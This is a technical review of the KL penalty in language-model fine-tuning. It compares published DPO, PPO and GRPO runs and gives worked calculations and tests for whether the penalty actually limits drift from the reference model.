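Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO at several values of β to train two open models, an SFT version of Mistral 7B and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2, which is an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. The SFT models were the references. They trained on 64,000 pairs of responses that GPT-4 had scored, and evaluated the results with the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. The table also shows how often the trained Mistral model gave the preferred response in a pair the higher probability.

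| β | Mistral score | Tulu 2 score | Pairs that Mistral ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| no DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output | 70.4% |

The last column is indirect evidence of drift. To reverse a pair's order, a model must change the two log-ratios by more than the original gap between the responses. Lower values of β reversed more pairs, so β affected how far the models moved. However, the score peaked and then fell while the ranking kept improving. A β of 0.01 worked best for Mistral but was already too low for Tulu 2, so the same β can have quite different effects on two models of the same size.

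Liu and colleagues also compared the trained Mistral models with their reference token by token on the validation responses. Tokens generally became less likely after DPO. Most changed little, but a small group changed a great deal, and lowering β enlarged that group. The team gives the example of a log-ratio of −10, which makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. Among common tokens, the end-of-sequence token, which stops the response, lost the most probability, and it lost more as β fell.

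The best Mistral model's answers averaged 359 tokens, up from 205 before DPO. DPO also lengthened answers in the three tasks that Singhal and colleagues studied, from 59 to 68 tokens on the RLCD conversations, from 203 to 248 on Stack Exchange and from 100 to 164 on the WebGPT questions.

A large fall in the probability of stopping doesn't imply an equally large KL. Suppose the reference would stop at a certain point half the time, and the trained model is 22,000 times less likely to stop there. The divergence at that point is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, with the trained model first, because the trained model almost never produces the token whose probability fell. With the reference first, it is about 4.7 nats. The penalty puts the trained model first, so it becomes large only where the reference was nearly certain to stop. If the reference would have stopped 99% of the time, continuing adds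 4.6 nats. This may help explain the team's observation that a KL constraint on whole sequences does not effectively prevent extreme changes to particular tokens.

The token statistics come from fixed text, so they can't replace a KL measured on the trained model's own responses. Such measurements are rare for DPO models. Amini and colleagues measured 6.76 nats per response for a GPT-2 film-review model, but its small size and narrow task make that figure a poor guide to the KL of a 7-billion-parameter assistant.

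Liu and colleagues say the KL between models is hard to estimate because of its high variance. They were discussing how to judge whether a reference model is similar enough to the model being trained, and unrelated models can be very far apart. But a few hundred responses would probably be enough to estimate the KL between a DPO model and its own SFT reference, by the bell-curve estimate given earlier. The team released its checkpoints, so anyone with a suitable GPU could measure it.

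The choice of reference also changes what β means. When the team replaced the SFT reference with a stronger model that training had not started from, the best β rose to 1.0, 50 to 100 times higher than before. For Mistral, the stronger reference was a later instruction-tuned Mistral, and the score improved from 16.25 to 20.25. For Tulu 2, it was Llama 3 70B, and the score improved less, from 10.46 to 11.17. In runs like these, the KL from the reference is above zero before training starts. Llama 3 and Tulu 2 also use different tokenizers, so a token-by-token KL between them isn't defined.

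### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

One run with a public log used checkable answers instead of a reward model. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo-2-7B, its open 7-billion-parameter model, with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others. The run started from the base model, with no supervised stage and no KL penalty (β = 0). Lambert reports in his lecture on regularization that over about a million episodes the reward climbed, while the logged KL rose and then fluctuated.

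Unusually, this run used the base model as the reference, so the logged KL covers the whole drift from pretraining, which none of OpenAI's figures do. It was also unusual for the team to record the KL when it wasn't part of the training objective, since this takes extra computation to score every response with the reference model. Recipes that don't use a reference model, such as those for Moonshot AI's recent Kimi models, produce no such log.

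Lambert calls the curve's shape healthy and says that a very large KL usually indicates a bug or a broken model. He does not say where the KL settled. The objective had no penalty to pull the model back, so the wandering is consistent with a model that kept changing in ways that did not affect the reward. Some of it may also be noise, because each logged point averages over a different batch of prompts.

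The OLMo run also differs from Anthropic's early reward-model runs, where reward rose linearly with the square root of the KL for much of training. If the OLMo reward was still rising while the KL fluctuated, that relation did not hold in the later part of the run.

The institute's public training code, open-instruct, now has a default β of 0.05. The code applies the penalty directly in the loss, as GopherCite's training did, so this β is not comparable with a PPO coefficient of 0.05.

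*Closing the Loop* (2026) reports the KL from the reference model during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems for looped language models, which pass text through the same layers several times. In a successful run on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the KL grew from 0.013 in the first 20 steps to 0.084 in the last 20. In a run on MATH, which contains harder competition problems, it reached only 0.003. Four other runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and their KL was still near 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps.

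In these runs, a low KL was a sign of failure. The researchers recommend watching the KL along with the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training signal pushes on the model's parameters, because persistently tiny values suggest a run is unlikely to improve the model. If the learning rate in the four slow runs was too small to move the model at all, a penalty could not have been the main cause of their low KL.

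The figures are reported without a unit, so 0.084 could mean nats per token or nats per response. If it is per token, the total over a 200-token solution would be about 17 nats, similar to OpenAI's summarisers. If it is per response, the model would have moved less than half as far from its reference as the 0.19 nats produced by choosing the better of two samples.

A general inequality can help to tell the two apart. Pinsker's inequality limits how much the probability of any outcome can change for a given per-response KL:

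$$|P_{\text{trained}}-P_{\text{reference}}|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

If the KL figure for GSM8K is per response, the model's accuracy cannot have changed by more than about 20 percentage points, measured with the same prompts and sampling settings as the KL. The limit is about 4 points for the MATH run and 1 point for the slow runs. A larger improvement would show that the figures are per token.

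### Where in a response the drift occurs

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used the KL to find which parts of a text had changed. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, Google's 12-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, to make fewer false claims. Programs can't easily verify such claims, so the reward came mainly from probes, small classifiers that use the model's internal activity to estimate whether it has properly corrected or withdrawn a claim. After 360 training steps, the model's ordinary answers contained 10% fewer false claims, and its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

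The team then computed the KL per token between the original and trained models, separately for claims that Gemini, another Google model, had judged supported and unsupported. The KL was 10 to 20% larger on the unsupported claims, with large variation between training runs that differed only in their random seed. This held for text sampled from either model.

The team measured KL on text from both models but used forward KL throughout, which normally puts the original model first. Averaged over the original model's text, this estimates KL(original‖trained) per token. Averaged over the trained model's text, it doesn't estimate the KL between the two models' responses in either direction. Neither average is the KL used in the RLHF penalty.

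Only about 16 of the 63 claims in a typical answer from the trained model were false. If claims are of similar length and the KL is 20% larger on the false ones, false claims account for about 29% of the divergence on claims, and claims that were already correct account for the other 71%. Training was therefore only slightly selective, although Prasad and colleagues take the larger KL on false claims as support for the view that it changed the model primarily on unsupported claims.

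### The open figures in one table

"First" in the direction column means the first model in KL(first‖second). A dash marks a value that does not accompany the result.

| Model pair | Direction | Unit | Coefficient | KL | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B after PPO, three tasks; SFT model | trained first | nats per response | 0.04 | rose, then usually fell; at most about 17 to 28 at the end | shape from Singhal and colleagues, appendix; limit calculated from their rewards |
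| Same models, stronger penalty | trained first | nats per response | 0.12 | at most about 2 to 7 at the end | calculated from the same paper's rewards |
| Pythia-1B after PPO or KLQ; SFT model | trained first | – | varied, default 0.05 | no steady relation with reward | *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, graph |
| GPT-2 film-review model after DPO; fine-tuned GPT-2 | trained first | nats per response | – | 6.76 | Amini and colleagues |
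| Mistral 7B after DPO; SFT model | log-ratios on fixed text, not a KL | per token | 0.1 to 0.005 | – | Liu and colleagues, graphs |
| OLMo-2-7B after GRPO; base model | – | – | 0 | rose, then wandered | Lambert, public training log |
| Looped model, GSM8K; reference policy | – | – | – | 0.013 rising to 0.084 | *Closing the Loop*, table |
| Looped model, MATH; reference policy | – | – | – | 0.003 | same |
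| Looped models, low learning rate; reference policy | – | – | – | about 0.0002 | same, text |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT; same model after training on probe rewards | original first (implied) | per token | – | 10 to 20% larger on unsupported claims | Prasad and colleagues, text |

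## How to test whether the penalty binds

A KL penalty binds if the model would have ended measurably further from its reference without it. Neither β nor the final KL is enough to establish this, but three tests give better evidence. The first two need only β and the reward and KL values in a training log, and the last needs another run:

1. Multiply β by the final KL and compare the result with the reward gained in training.
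2. Estimate how much reward the last nat of drift added and compare it with β.
3. Repeat the run with β = 0 and compare the KL values.

### The penalty as a share of the reward gained

The penalty subtracts β times the KL from the average reward. In a run that improved its penalised score, this amount lies between zero and the reward gained, so it makes sense to express it as a share of the gain.

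To find the share that a binding penalty would produce, suppose that the gain in reward is $a\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the relation that Anthropic saw for much of its training. The slope $a$ says how quickly drift earns reward. The penalised score is then $a\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, and it peaks where its derivative is zero:

$$\frac{a}{2\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}}=\beta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{KL}_{\text{opt}}=\left(\frac{a}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

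At that point the reward gained is $a^2/2\beta$ and the penalty is $a^2/4\beta$, so the penalty is half the gain. A run that has reached this share has gone as far as the penalty allows. If the penalty is a share $s$ of the gain, the run has covered a fraction $4s^2$ of the optimal KL. For example, a run whose penalty is 25% of the gain has covered 25% of the optimal KL, and one whose penalty is 10% of the gain has covered only 4%.

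The gain has to be measured in the reward model's units, and human preference is a poor substitute. For the largest WebGPT model, the penalty was about 0.24 points. People preferred its answers to the supervised model's 58% of the time, which corresponds to a gain of 0.32 points. The penalty would then be 74% of the gain, which would mean the run went further than the penalty should have allowed. More likely, the reward model's score rose by more than 0.32 points, as usually happens when a model trains against it.

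### The reward from the last nat

The one-half rule depends on the square-root relation, but a more general rule does not. Let $R$ be the average reward of the optimal model for a given β, and let $K$ be its KL from the reference. The formula for the optimal model gives

$$K=\frac{R}{\beta}-\log Z$$

A small change in $1/\beta$ changes $\log Z$ by $R$ times that amount. Those two effects cancel, which leaves

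$$dK=\frac{dR}{\beta},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{dR}{dK}=\beta$$

At the optimum, the last nat of drift raises the reward by exactly β, whatever the shape of the reward. If the last nat raised the reward by much more than β, something other than the penalty stopped the model from drifting further.

To apply the rule, a developer takes two checkpoints from late in training and divides the difference in reward by the difference in KL. Suppose the reward rose from 2.00 to 2.08 while the KL rose from 10 to 12 nats, a gain of 0.04 per nat. If β is 0.02, the gain is twice the penalty, and the run probably ended because it reached its step limit. If β is 0.05, the penalty is larger than the gain, so further training should bring the KL down, as it did late in Singhal and colleagues' runs. The checkpoints should share one set of held-out prompts because rewards from different batches of prompts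 are noisy, and using more than two checkpoints makes the estimate more reliable.

The most informative case is a run whose KL has levelled off. If reward was rising by about β per nat of KL just before the plateau, the penalty stopped the drift. A much larger gain per nat means something else stopped it, such as a learning rate that had decayed almost to zero.

Developers can also use the rule in reverse to estimate the slope, which must have been $a=2\beta\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ if the penalty stopped the run. OpenAI's three comparable summarisation runs from 2020 had coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 and ended at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, which implies slopes of 0.39, 0.43 and 0.44. We would expect slopes this similar if reward grew with the square root of KL and the penalty determined where each run stopped. Three runs are limited evidence, but the similarity is hard to explain if the penalty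 had no effect.

### Anthropic's coefficient

Anthropic's first RLHF assistant used a coefficient of 0.001 and typically had a KL below 100 nats, so the penalty was typically at most about 0.1 reward points, equivalent to a 52.5% preference. Both tests also need the slope, which Anthropic shows only as lines on graphs. The slopes in the table are illustrative, not taken from Anthropic's paper, and the other columns follow from the formulas above.

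| Assumed slope $a$ | Reward gained at 100 nats | Penalty as a share of the gain | Reward from the last nat, as a multiple of β | Optimal KL at β = 0.001 | Optimal KL at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2% | 25 | 62,500 nats | 156 nats |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 4% | 12.5 | 15,625 nats | 39 nats |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 10% | 5 | 2,500 nats | 6.3 nats |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 50% | 1 | 100 nats | 0.25 nats |

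The largest optimal KL values, such as 62,500 nats, mean only that some other limit would end the run before KL got that high. If the reference model gave every token in a 128-token response a one-in-50,000 chance, the log-ratio would be at most about 1,400 nats, and no useful model would write such text. Reward would stop following the square root of KL long before 62,500 nats.

For the penalty to bind at 100 nats, the slope would have to be only 0.02. Training would then have gained 0.2 reward points in total, equivalent to a 55% preference over the starting model, which would hardly justify the effort. Anthropic's view that the penalty might be unnecessary is therefore well supported for its own settings. The same slope can lead to a very different conclusion at OpenAI's β of 0.02, which is 20 times Anthropic's and makes the optimal KL 400 times smaller.

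These calculations treat all drift alike, but incidental wording changes that earn no reward are an exception, because any positive β penalizes them. When β is 0.001, though, the penalty is so weak that training noise could easily outweigh it.

### Rerunning with β = 0

A developer can test whether the penalty binds, without assuming anything about the reward, by rerunning training with β set to zero and the same starting model, prompts, learning rate and number of steps. The reference model still has to score the responses so that the KL can be logged. The log has to store the KL itself, because β times the KL will be zero throughout.

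Each setting needs several runs, because the random seed alone can change the final KL, so a gap between single runs may have nothing to do with the penalty. It also helps to compare the KL at several points during training. If the KL of both versions is still rising together when training ends, the penalty didn't bind in that many steps, but it might have in a longer run.

The comparison should include quality as well as KL. A penalty can keep a model closer to its reference without making its answers better than those of an unpenalised model whose training stopped at the same KL.

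### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran the most careful published test of this kind. Human judgements would have been too expensive to collect throughout training, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" model instead. They scored 100,000 pairs of responses with it and marked the higher-scoring response in each as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, then trained language models against the proxies with PPO. The gold score could then stand in for true quality throughout a run.

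The penalty experiment varied only the coefficient, with a language model and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. With no penalty, the KL from the initial model grew roughly quadratically with the number of steps. With larger coefficients it levelled off, so those penalties did bind.

Quadratic growth also shows that an unpenalised model's small changes keep pointing in the same direction. They add up, so twice as many steps produce twice the change and four times the KL. If each step pointed in a random direction, the KL would grow only in proportion to the number of steps. Stopping a run with quadratic growth halfway leaves the model at about a quarter of the KL it would have reached, so limiting the number of steps is an effective way to control drift.

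Runs with different penalty coefficients followed the same curve of gold score against KL, so the penalty did not improve the trade-off between quality and drift. A larger coefficient only made the gold score settle earlier on that curve. Gao and colleagues therefore describe the penalty's effect as similar to early stopping.

At a given KL, a penalised model had a higher proxy score than an unpenalised one but no better gold score. One reading is that the penalty removed drift that did not raise the proxy score, so a larger share of the remaining drift raised it, but the higher score did not reflect a real improvement. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, the team set it to zero in all its other reinforcement learning experiments.

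Those experiments produced a formula for the gold score. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and two fitted constants, α and γ, it is

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\gamma\log d)$$

The score peaks where $\log d=\alpha/\gamma-1$. (The paper writes γ as β, which is the KL coefficient here.) The formula was fitted to the data, and the team notes that it probably fails close to zero. In these experiments γ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while α stayed about the same, so a larger proxy allowed more drift before true quality peaked. Changing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly moved the peak.

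The best stopping point therefore depended on the reward model, and the formula doesn't include the penalty coefficient β. A penalty stops a run where the proxy score is rising by β per nat of KL, which could be before or after the gold score peaks. A developer who knows the KL at the peak can reach it just as well with a KL budget, as the WebGPT team did, and a budget doesn't depend on the scale of the reward.

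Gao and colleagues give KL values in their text only for best-of-n sampling. They show their reinforcement learning results as curves, which can't be used for the share test because the scores were rescaled after training. Multiplying a coefficient by a KL read from the graph and comparing it with the plotted reward would mix two scales.

The paper warns that the result on the penalty "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", the settings that developers choose before training. The team mostly used PPO's default settings and had already seen some evidence of this sensitivity. Even with β set to zero, some restraint remained, because PPO discourages large changes at each update. According to the paper, this restraint makes the KL from the initial model grow much more slowly. In these experiments it also seemed to produce less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though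 the team could not explain why.

### InstructGPT's two sweeps

The InstructGPT team had tested the coefficient β earlier in 2022. Human raters scored the overall quality of answers from 1 to 7, and the team compared average ratings across values of β. Both β = 0 and β = 2 gave poor results. The best values were around 0.01 and 0.02, and the team used 0.02.

The poor result at β = 2 is easy to explain, because with the illustrative slope of 0.5 the optimal KL is about 0.016 nats, so reinforcement learning would leave the model almost unchanged. The poor result at β = 0 is more relevant to whether the penalty binds, because it suggests that a coefficient as small as 0.01 changed the outcome of training. Without KL values, though, these runs show an effect on quality but not directly on drift.

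In the other sweep, described earlier, raising the penalty against pretrained GPT did not restore benchmark results, even at β = 2. The paper's scores on SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, suggest one reason. The scores below are out of 100 and were measured with worked examples in the prompt.

| Model size | Pretrained GPT | Supervised baseline | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
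| 1.3 billion | 58.9 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
| 175 billion | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |

The sweep used the 1.3-billion-parameter model. At that size, the supervised baseline had already lost about 12 points, and PPO recovered a little of that. PPO started from a different model, which had also been through supervised training. A penalty against pretrained GPT might therefore have to reverse earlier damage as well as prevent new damage. For the 175-billion-parameter model, PPO caused most of the loss.

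Mixing in pretraining text addressed the lost skills more directly. The team used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode and multiplied the pretraining gradients by 27.8. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, any multiplier of 20 or more recovered the lost scores. The pretraining text and the KL penalty served different purposes, and the ratings sweep shows that the team still needed to tune β after adding the text.

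### Why these results can all be true

The KL penalty was no better than early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiment, necessary for good ratings in InstructGPT's, and probably unnecessary in Anthropic's. The first two results conflict less than they appear to. If an unpenalised InstructGPT run of the standard length went past the point where true quality peaks, a small penalty would improve the ratings by keeping the model closer to that peak. Stopping the unpenalised run sooner might have worked just as well, as Gao and colleagues would predict. The InstructGPT sweep doesn't test this because it compares penalty coefficients, not stopping points.

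Several other differences also affect whether a given β binds:

β can only be interpreted relative to the spread of the reward model's scores. Under the square-root relation, doubling the spread at a fixed β quadruples the optimal KL. The projects trained separate reward models on different comparisons, so one point of reward may not mean the same thing in each.

Longer responses accumulate more KL. InstructGPT allowed up to 1,000 tokens and Anthropic, in most runs, up to 128. Suppose a model drifts by 0.1 nats per token and its responses reach these limits. InstructGPT's penalty would be 0.02 × 100, or 2 reward points, and Anthropic's would be 0.001 × 12.8, or about 0.013. InstructGPT's penalty would be about 150 times larger, with a factor of 20 from the coefficient and about 8 from length. Typical responses were shorter than the limits, so the real gap was probably smaller.

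A higher learning rate moves a model further from its reference in the same number of steps, so the same penalty coefficient may bind in a fast run and have no effect in a slow one. It can also make training fail. For InstructGPT models of 1.3 and 6 billion parameters trained without pretraining text mixed into RLHF, every run with a learning rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ became unstable. Models trained with pretraining text were less sensitive.

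The InstructGPT models in the ratings sweep also trained on pretraining text, which restrains drift on that kind of text whatever the value of β. Gao and colleagues don't list pretraining text among their settings, so their runs lacked this restraint.

The experiments also used different judges. Human raters can notice faults that a gold reward model misses, so a penalty could improve human ratings at a given KL without improving the gold score. None of the published experiments discussed here measured both.

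### A coefficient sweep on checkable answers

A more recent study, *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), tested penalty coefficients of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The team trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each starting model was also the reference. The team updated the model once on each batch, so the samples always came from the current model.

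The table gives Qwen's accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem test, with the penalty included in the reward, as is usual in RLHF. Accuracy fell as the penalty coefficient rose. Before training, the model solved 26.3% of the problems.

| β | Accuracy after training | KL at least, nats per response | KL at most, nats per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64.0% | 0.31 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 0.27 | 3.5 |
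| 0.3 | 51.7% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 38.3% | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The study doesn't report the KL its penalty used, so the last two columns are calculated from its accuracies. The minimum is the divergence between two models that differ only in how often they answer correctly, and any other change would add to it. The maximum is the gain in accuracy divided by β, the same limit that applied to Singhal and colleagues' runs. Here it also assumes the test problems resemble the training problems.

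These limits show that the penalty was binding at β = 1. That model moved at most 0.12 nats, while the model at β = 0.05 moved at least 0.31. The coefficient was the only setting that changed, so it must explain the difference. The comparison can't separate β = 0.05 from β = 0.1 because their ranges overlap.

The calculation assumes that the evaluation used ordinary random sampling. The paper lists a min-p sampling cut-off of 1.0, which would always select the most likely token if applied literally. But the team averaged accuracy over 32 attempts at each problem, which would be pointless if every attempt gave the same answer, so the listed value is probably a mistake.

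With a 0-or-1 reward, no run can gain more than one point, so at β = 0.05 the penalty outweighs any possible gain once the model moves more than 20 nats from its reference, however long it trains. The same β sets no such limit when the reward model's scores have no upper bound. The 1.3-billion-parameter summariser that OpenAI trained at β = 0.05 reached 18 nats, at least twice as far as this Qwen model.

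### When the code applies a different penalty

Shah and colleagues also found that the same β can apply a correct penalty, no penalty, or one that pushes the model the wrong way, depending on the estimator and on whether the code puts it in the reward or the training loss. They tested both placements with the plain log-ratio and the corrected log-ratio, which software often calls K1 and K3.

If the penalty is in the reward, the code treats each response's KL estimate as a constant and makes responses with high estimates less likely. If it is in the loss, the code calculates how the estimate changes with the model's parameters. The two methods give different gradients, so they can change the parameters in different directions and by different amounts.

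In the running example, the trained model gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference model gives each one half. A small increase in the log odds of the first response raises the true KL by 0.198 times that increase, so a correct penalty should push the log odds back down with a strength of 0.198β. The table lists the average push from each version of the penalty, calculated for this example, beside the behaviour that Shah and colleagues observed in real models.

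| Estimator and placement | Push towards the reference | Behaviour in training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio in the reward | 0.198 (correct) | stable, higher accuracy |
| Log-ratio in the loss | 0 | unstable at some coefficients |
| Corrected log-ratio in the reward | −0.202 | partial or complete collapse at every nonzero coefficient |
| Corrected log-ratio in the loss | 0.400 | stable, lower accuracy |

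A log-ratio in the loss has no effect on average because the contributions from different responses cancel. For example, a response that contributes 0.1 and occurs 90% of the time cancels one that contributes −0.9 and occurs 10% of the time. Setting β to 1 should therefore give the same result as setting it to 0, apart from added noise. Where the Qwen runs stayed stable, their accuracy was similar to training without a penalty, but the noise destabilised other runs. With four updates on each batch instead of one, training collapsed at every nonzero coefficient.

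The problem is worse with the corrected log-ratio in the reward. This estimate is never negative, so it can only penalize a response. In the example, the penalty is 0.143 for the common response and 2.391 for the rare one, so training makes the rare response rarer still and moves the model further from the reference. The plain log-ratio avoids this because its value for the rare response is −1.609, which acts as a bonus. The paper attributes the collapse to the bias and variance of the corrected version, and the example shows how such a bias can reverse the penalty's effect.

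A corrected log-ratio in the loss, popularised by GRPO, pulls the model towards the reference. But its gradient is that of the token-level KL(reference‖model), the opposite of the usual direction, so β in a GRPO recipe is not the reward deducted per nat of KL, as it is in standard RLHF. Adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient when the samples come from the current model. In the example, the two contributions, −0.202 and 0.400, sum to 0.198.

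Of the two stable versions, the log-ratio in the reward gave Qwen accuracies on mathematics tests that were on average 6% higher, in relative terms, than the corrected log-ratio in the loss at β = 0.05. The advantage was 19% on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of training. For Llama the pattern was reversed, with gains of 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. The team plotted the KL divergence with the reference first for some of the Qwen models, and found it was lower with the corrected log-ratio in the loss. They say that this doesn't explain the difference in accuracy.

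Anyone testing whether a penalty binds should therefore first check which version of the penalty the code applies. If a rerun at β = 0 matches the original run, the coefficient may have been too small, or the penalty may have had no average effect at any coefficient. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put the plain log-ratio in the reward in three open training libraries, VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL.

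The study also found a case where a very small penalty mattered. To save time, large training systems often let some machines generate responses while others update the model, so the responses come from slightly older versions of the model. The team set this delay high, at 10, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a number puzzle. Training was unstable without a penalty. At β = 0.005, it was stable with either the log-ratio in the reward or the corrected log-ratio in the loss, but not with the other two versions of the penalty.

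At that coefficient, the Qwen2.5-7B run gained about 0.40 in reward on MATH500, which puts its KL at no more than about 80 nats. The rerun without the penalty showed that the penalty mattered, because it was preventing the instability that out-of-date samples cause. Neither the share test nor the marginal test measures that effect. A developer who looked only at the reward and β might conclude from such a loose ceiling that the penalty was too weak to matter.

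## What limits drift when there is no penalty

Setting β to zero removes the only term in the training objective that depends on the reference model. Other parts of the training setup still slow the drift, and most of them are also present when there is a penalty. They limit the size and number of updates, the weights that training can change, or the outputs it can reinforce, but none of them measures how far the model has moved from the reference model.

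### Clipping, learning rates and early stopping

Each round of PPO samples a batch of responses from the model, then updates the model on them, often several times. For every sampled token, PPO computes the ratio of its probability under the updated model to its probability when it was sampled. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a fixed range, often 0.8 to 1.2. With that range, if a token appeared in a good response and its probability has already risen by 20%, raising it further does not improve the training objective until the next round.

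The next round measures its ratios from the newest model, so the changes can compound. If each round raised a token's probability by 20%, a token that started at one in 10,000 would reach one half after 47 rounds. The divergence from the original model at that position would then be about 3.9 nats, although no single round exceeded the clipping limit. Clipping therefore slows drift from the original model but does not cap it. This fits the runs at β = 0 in which Gao and colleagues attributed slower KL growth to clipping.

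Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because every ratio equals 1. If a team updates the model only once per batch, clipping does not limit drift unless the samples come from an older version of the model or from software that computes slightly different probabilities.

A low learning rate limits the size of each update. Rates around 10⁻⁶ are common in reinforcement learning on language models. At that rate AdamW, a widely used optimiser, moves each weight by roughly 10⁻⁶ at most per step, so 500 steps can move it by up to about 0.0005. Small changes across many weights can still alter a model's outputs a great deal, as Lee and colleagues found with GPT-2.

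In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a low learning rate makes other limits unnecessary. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Two methods with no limit on the size of changes to the model collapsed during training despite the low learning rate.

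Early stopping limits the number of updates, but developers need a signal for when to stop. The Allen Institute for AI used benchmark scores for TMax-9B, a model that works in a computer terminal. According to the model card, training ran for 500 steps, and the institute released the model from step 200 because it scored best on a set of terminal tasks. This choice also excluded any drift from the last 300 steps.

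### Learning from the model's own samples

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model produces. For a simplified model with one adjustable score per response, a small step on the average reward changes the score of response $y$ in proportion to

$$p(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the model's average reward. A response that the model writes once in a million attempts thus gets a push a million times weaker than its reward alone would suggest. In practice it may get none. A 500-step TMax run uses 8 tasks per step and 32 attempts at each, or 128,000 attempts. A behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts has about a 12% chance of appearing even once, if its frequency stays the same.

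This limit can also remove whole tasks from training. In *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), all 32 attempts failed on roughly 40% of the sampled tasks. The code discards these groups of attempts because identical rewards don't indicate which attempts to reinforce.

Amplifying a rare behaviour also requires a large KL divergence. If the reference shows a behaviour with probability $q$ and the trained model always shows it, the divergence is at least $\ln(1/q)$, as in the one-in-a-million example earlier. By this formula, the 6 to 18 nats in OpenAI's papers would correspond to behaviours that the reference shows between once in 400 and once in 66 million responses.

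Sampling doesn't set a firm limit on drift either, because each round draws from a model that earlier rounds have changed. Outputs too rare to sample at the start can become common after many small shifts. Ziegler and colleagues' penalty-free model learned only from its own samples and still ended up writing gibberish. Lambert nevertheless argues, based on comparisons with supervised fine-tuning, that training on the model's own samples biases reinforcement learning towards solutions close to the original model even without a penalty.

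### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Singhal and colleagues used to save memory, limits training to small additions to a model's frozen weights. For a frozen matrix $W$, the layer computes

$$h_{\text{out}}=\Big(W+\frac{\alpha}{k}BA\Big)h_{\text{in}}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the trained matrices, $k$ is their rank and α is a scaling factor. The rank is small, so the additions can change the layer only along a few directions.

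In 2023, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer used LoRA to test whether RLHF needs the KL penalty. Their paper, *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, describes PPO training on LLaMA-7B with rank-8 LoRA applied only to the attention layers. This left about 0.2% of the parameters trainable and cut the hardware from eight A100 GPUs to two. They started from the public SFT model in AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for testing RLHF methods, and scored outputs with AlpacaFarm's public reward model.

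Each configuration was run three times, and the runs with a penalty used β = 0.02. After 100 steps, a group of language models compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The table gives the share of comparisons that each model won.

| Training method | Penalty on each token | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no reinforcement learning | none | 37.0% |
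| AlpacaFarm's published PPO model, all weights trained | log-ratio, with negative values set to zero | 46.7% |
| LoRA | log-ratio, with negative values set to zero | 47.5% |
| LoRA | plain log-ratio | 46.7% |
| LoRA | half the squared log-ratio | 47.1% |
| LoRA | corrected log-ratio | 49.0% |
| LoRA | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 49.8% |
| LoRA | none | 48.2% |

Removing the penalty raised the win rate by 0.7 points over the comparable LoRA run, but that is only about six of the 805 instructions, so it is weak evidence that removal helped. The best result came from a penalty based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their average. Sun and colleagues' version limits the penalty to about 0.35 nats per token, whereas a plain log-ratio has no upper limit. This cap may explain the better result, but they didn't test that.

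The penalty restrained drift in these runs but was unnecessary for the win rate. By step 180, the model without a penalty had about six times the KL of the model with the plain log-ratio penalty, yet its win rate stayed between 47% and 49%. The KL also grew quickly with the corrected log-ratio, as expected from Shah and colleagues' later analysis of that estimator in the reward.

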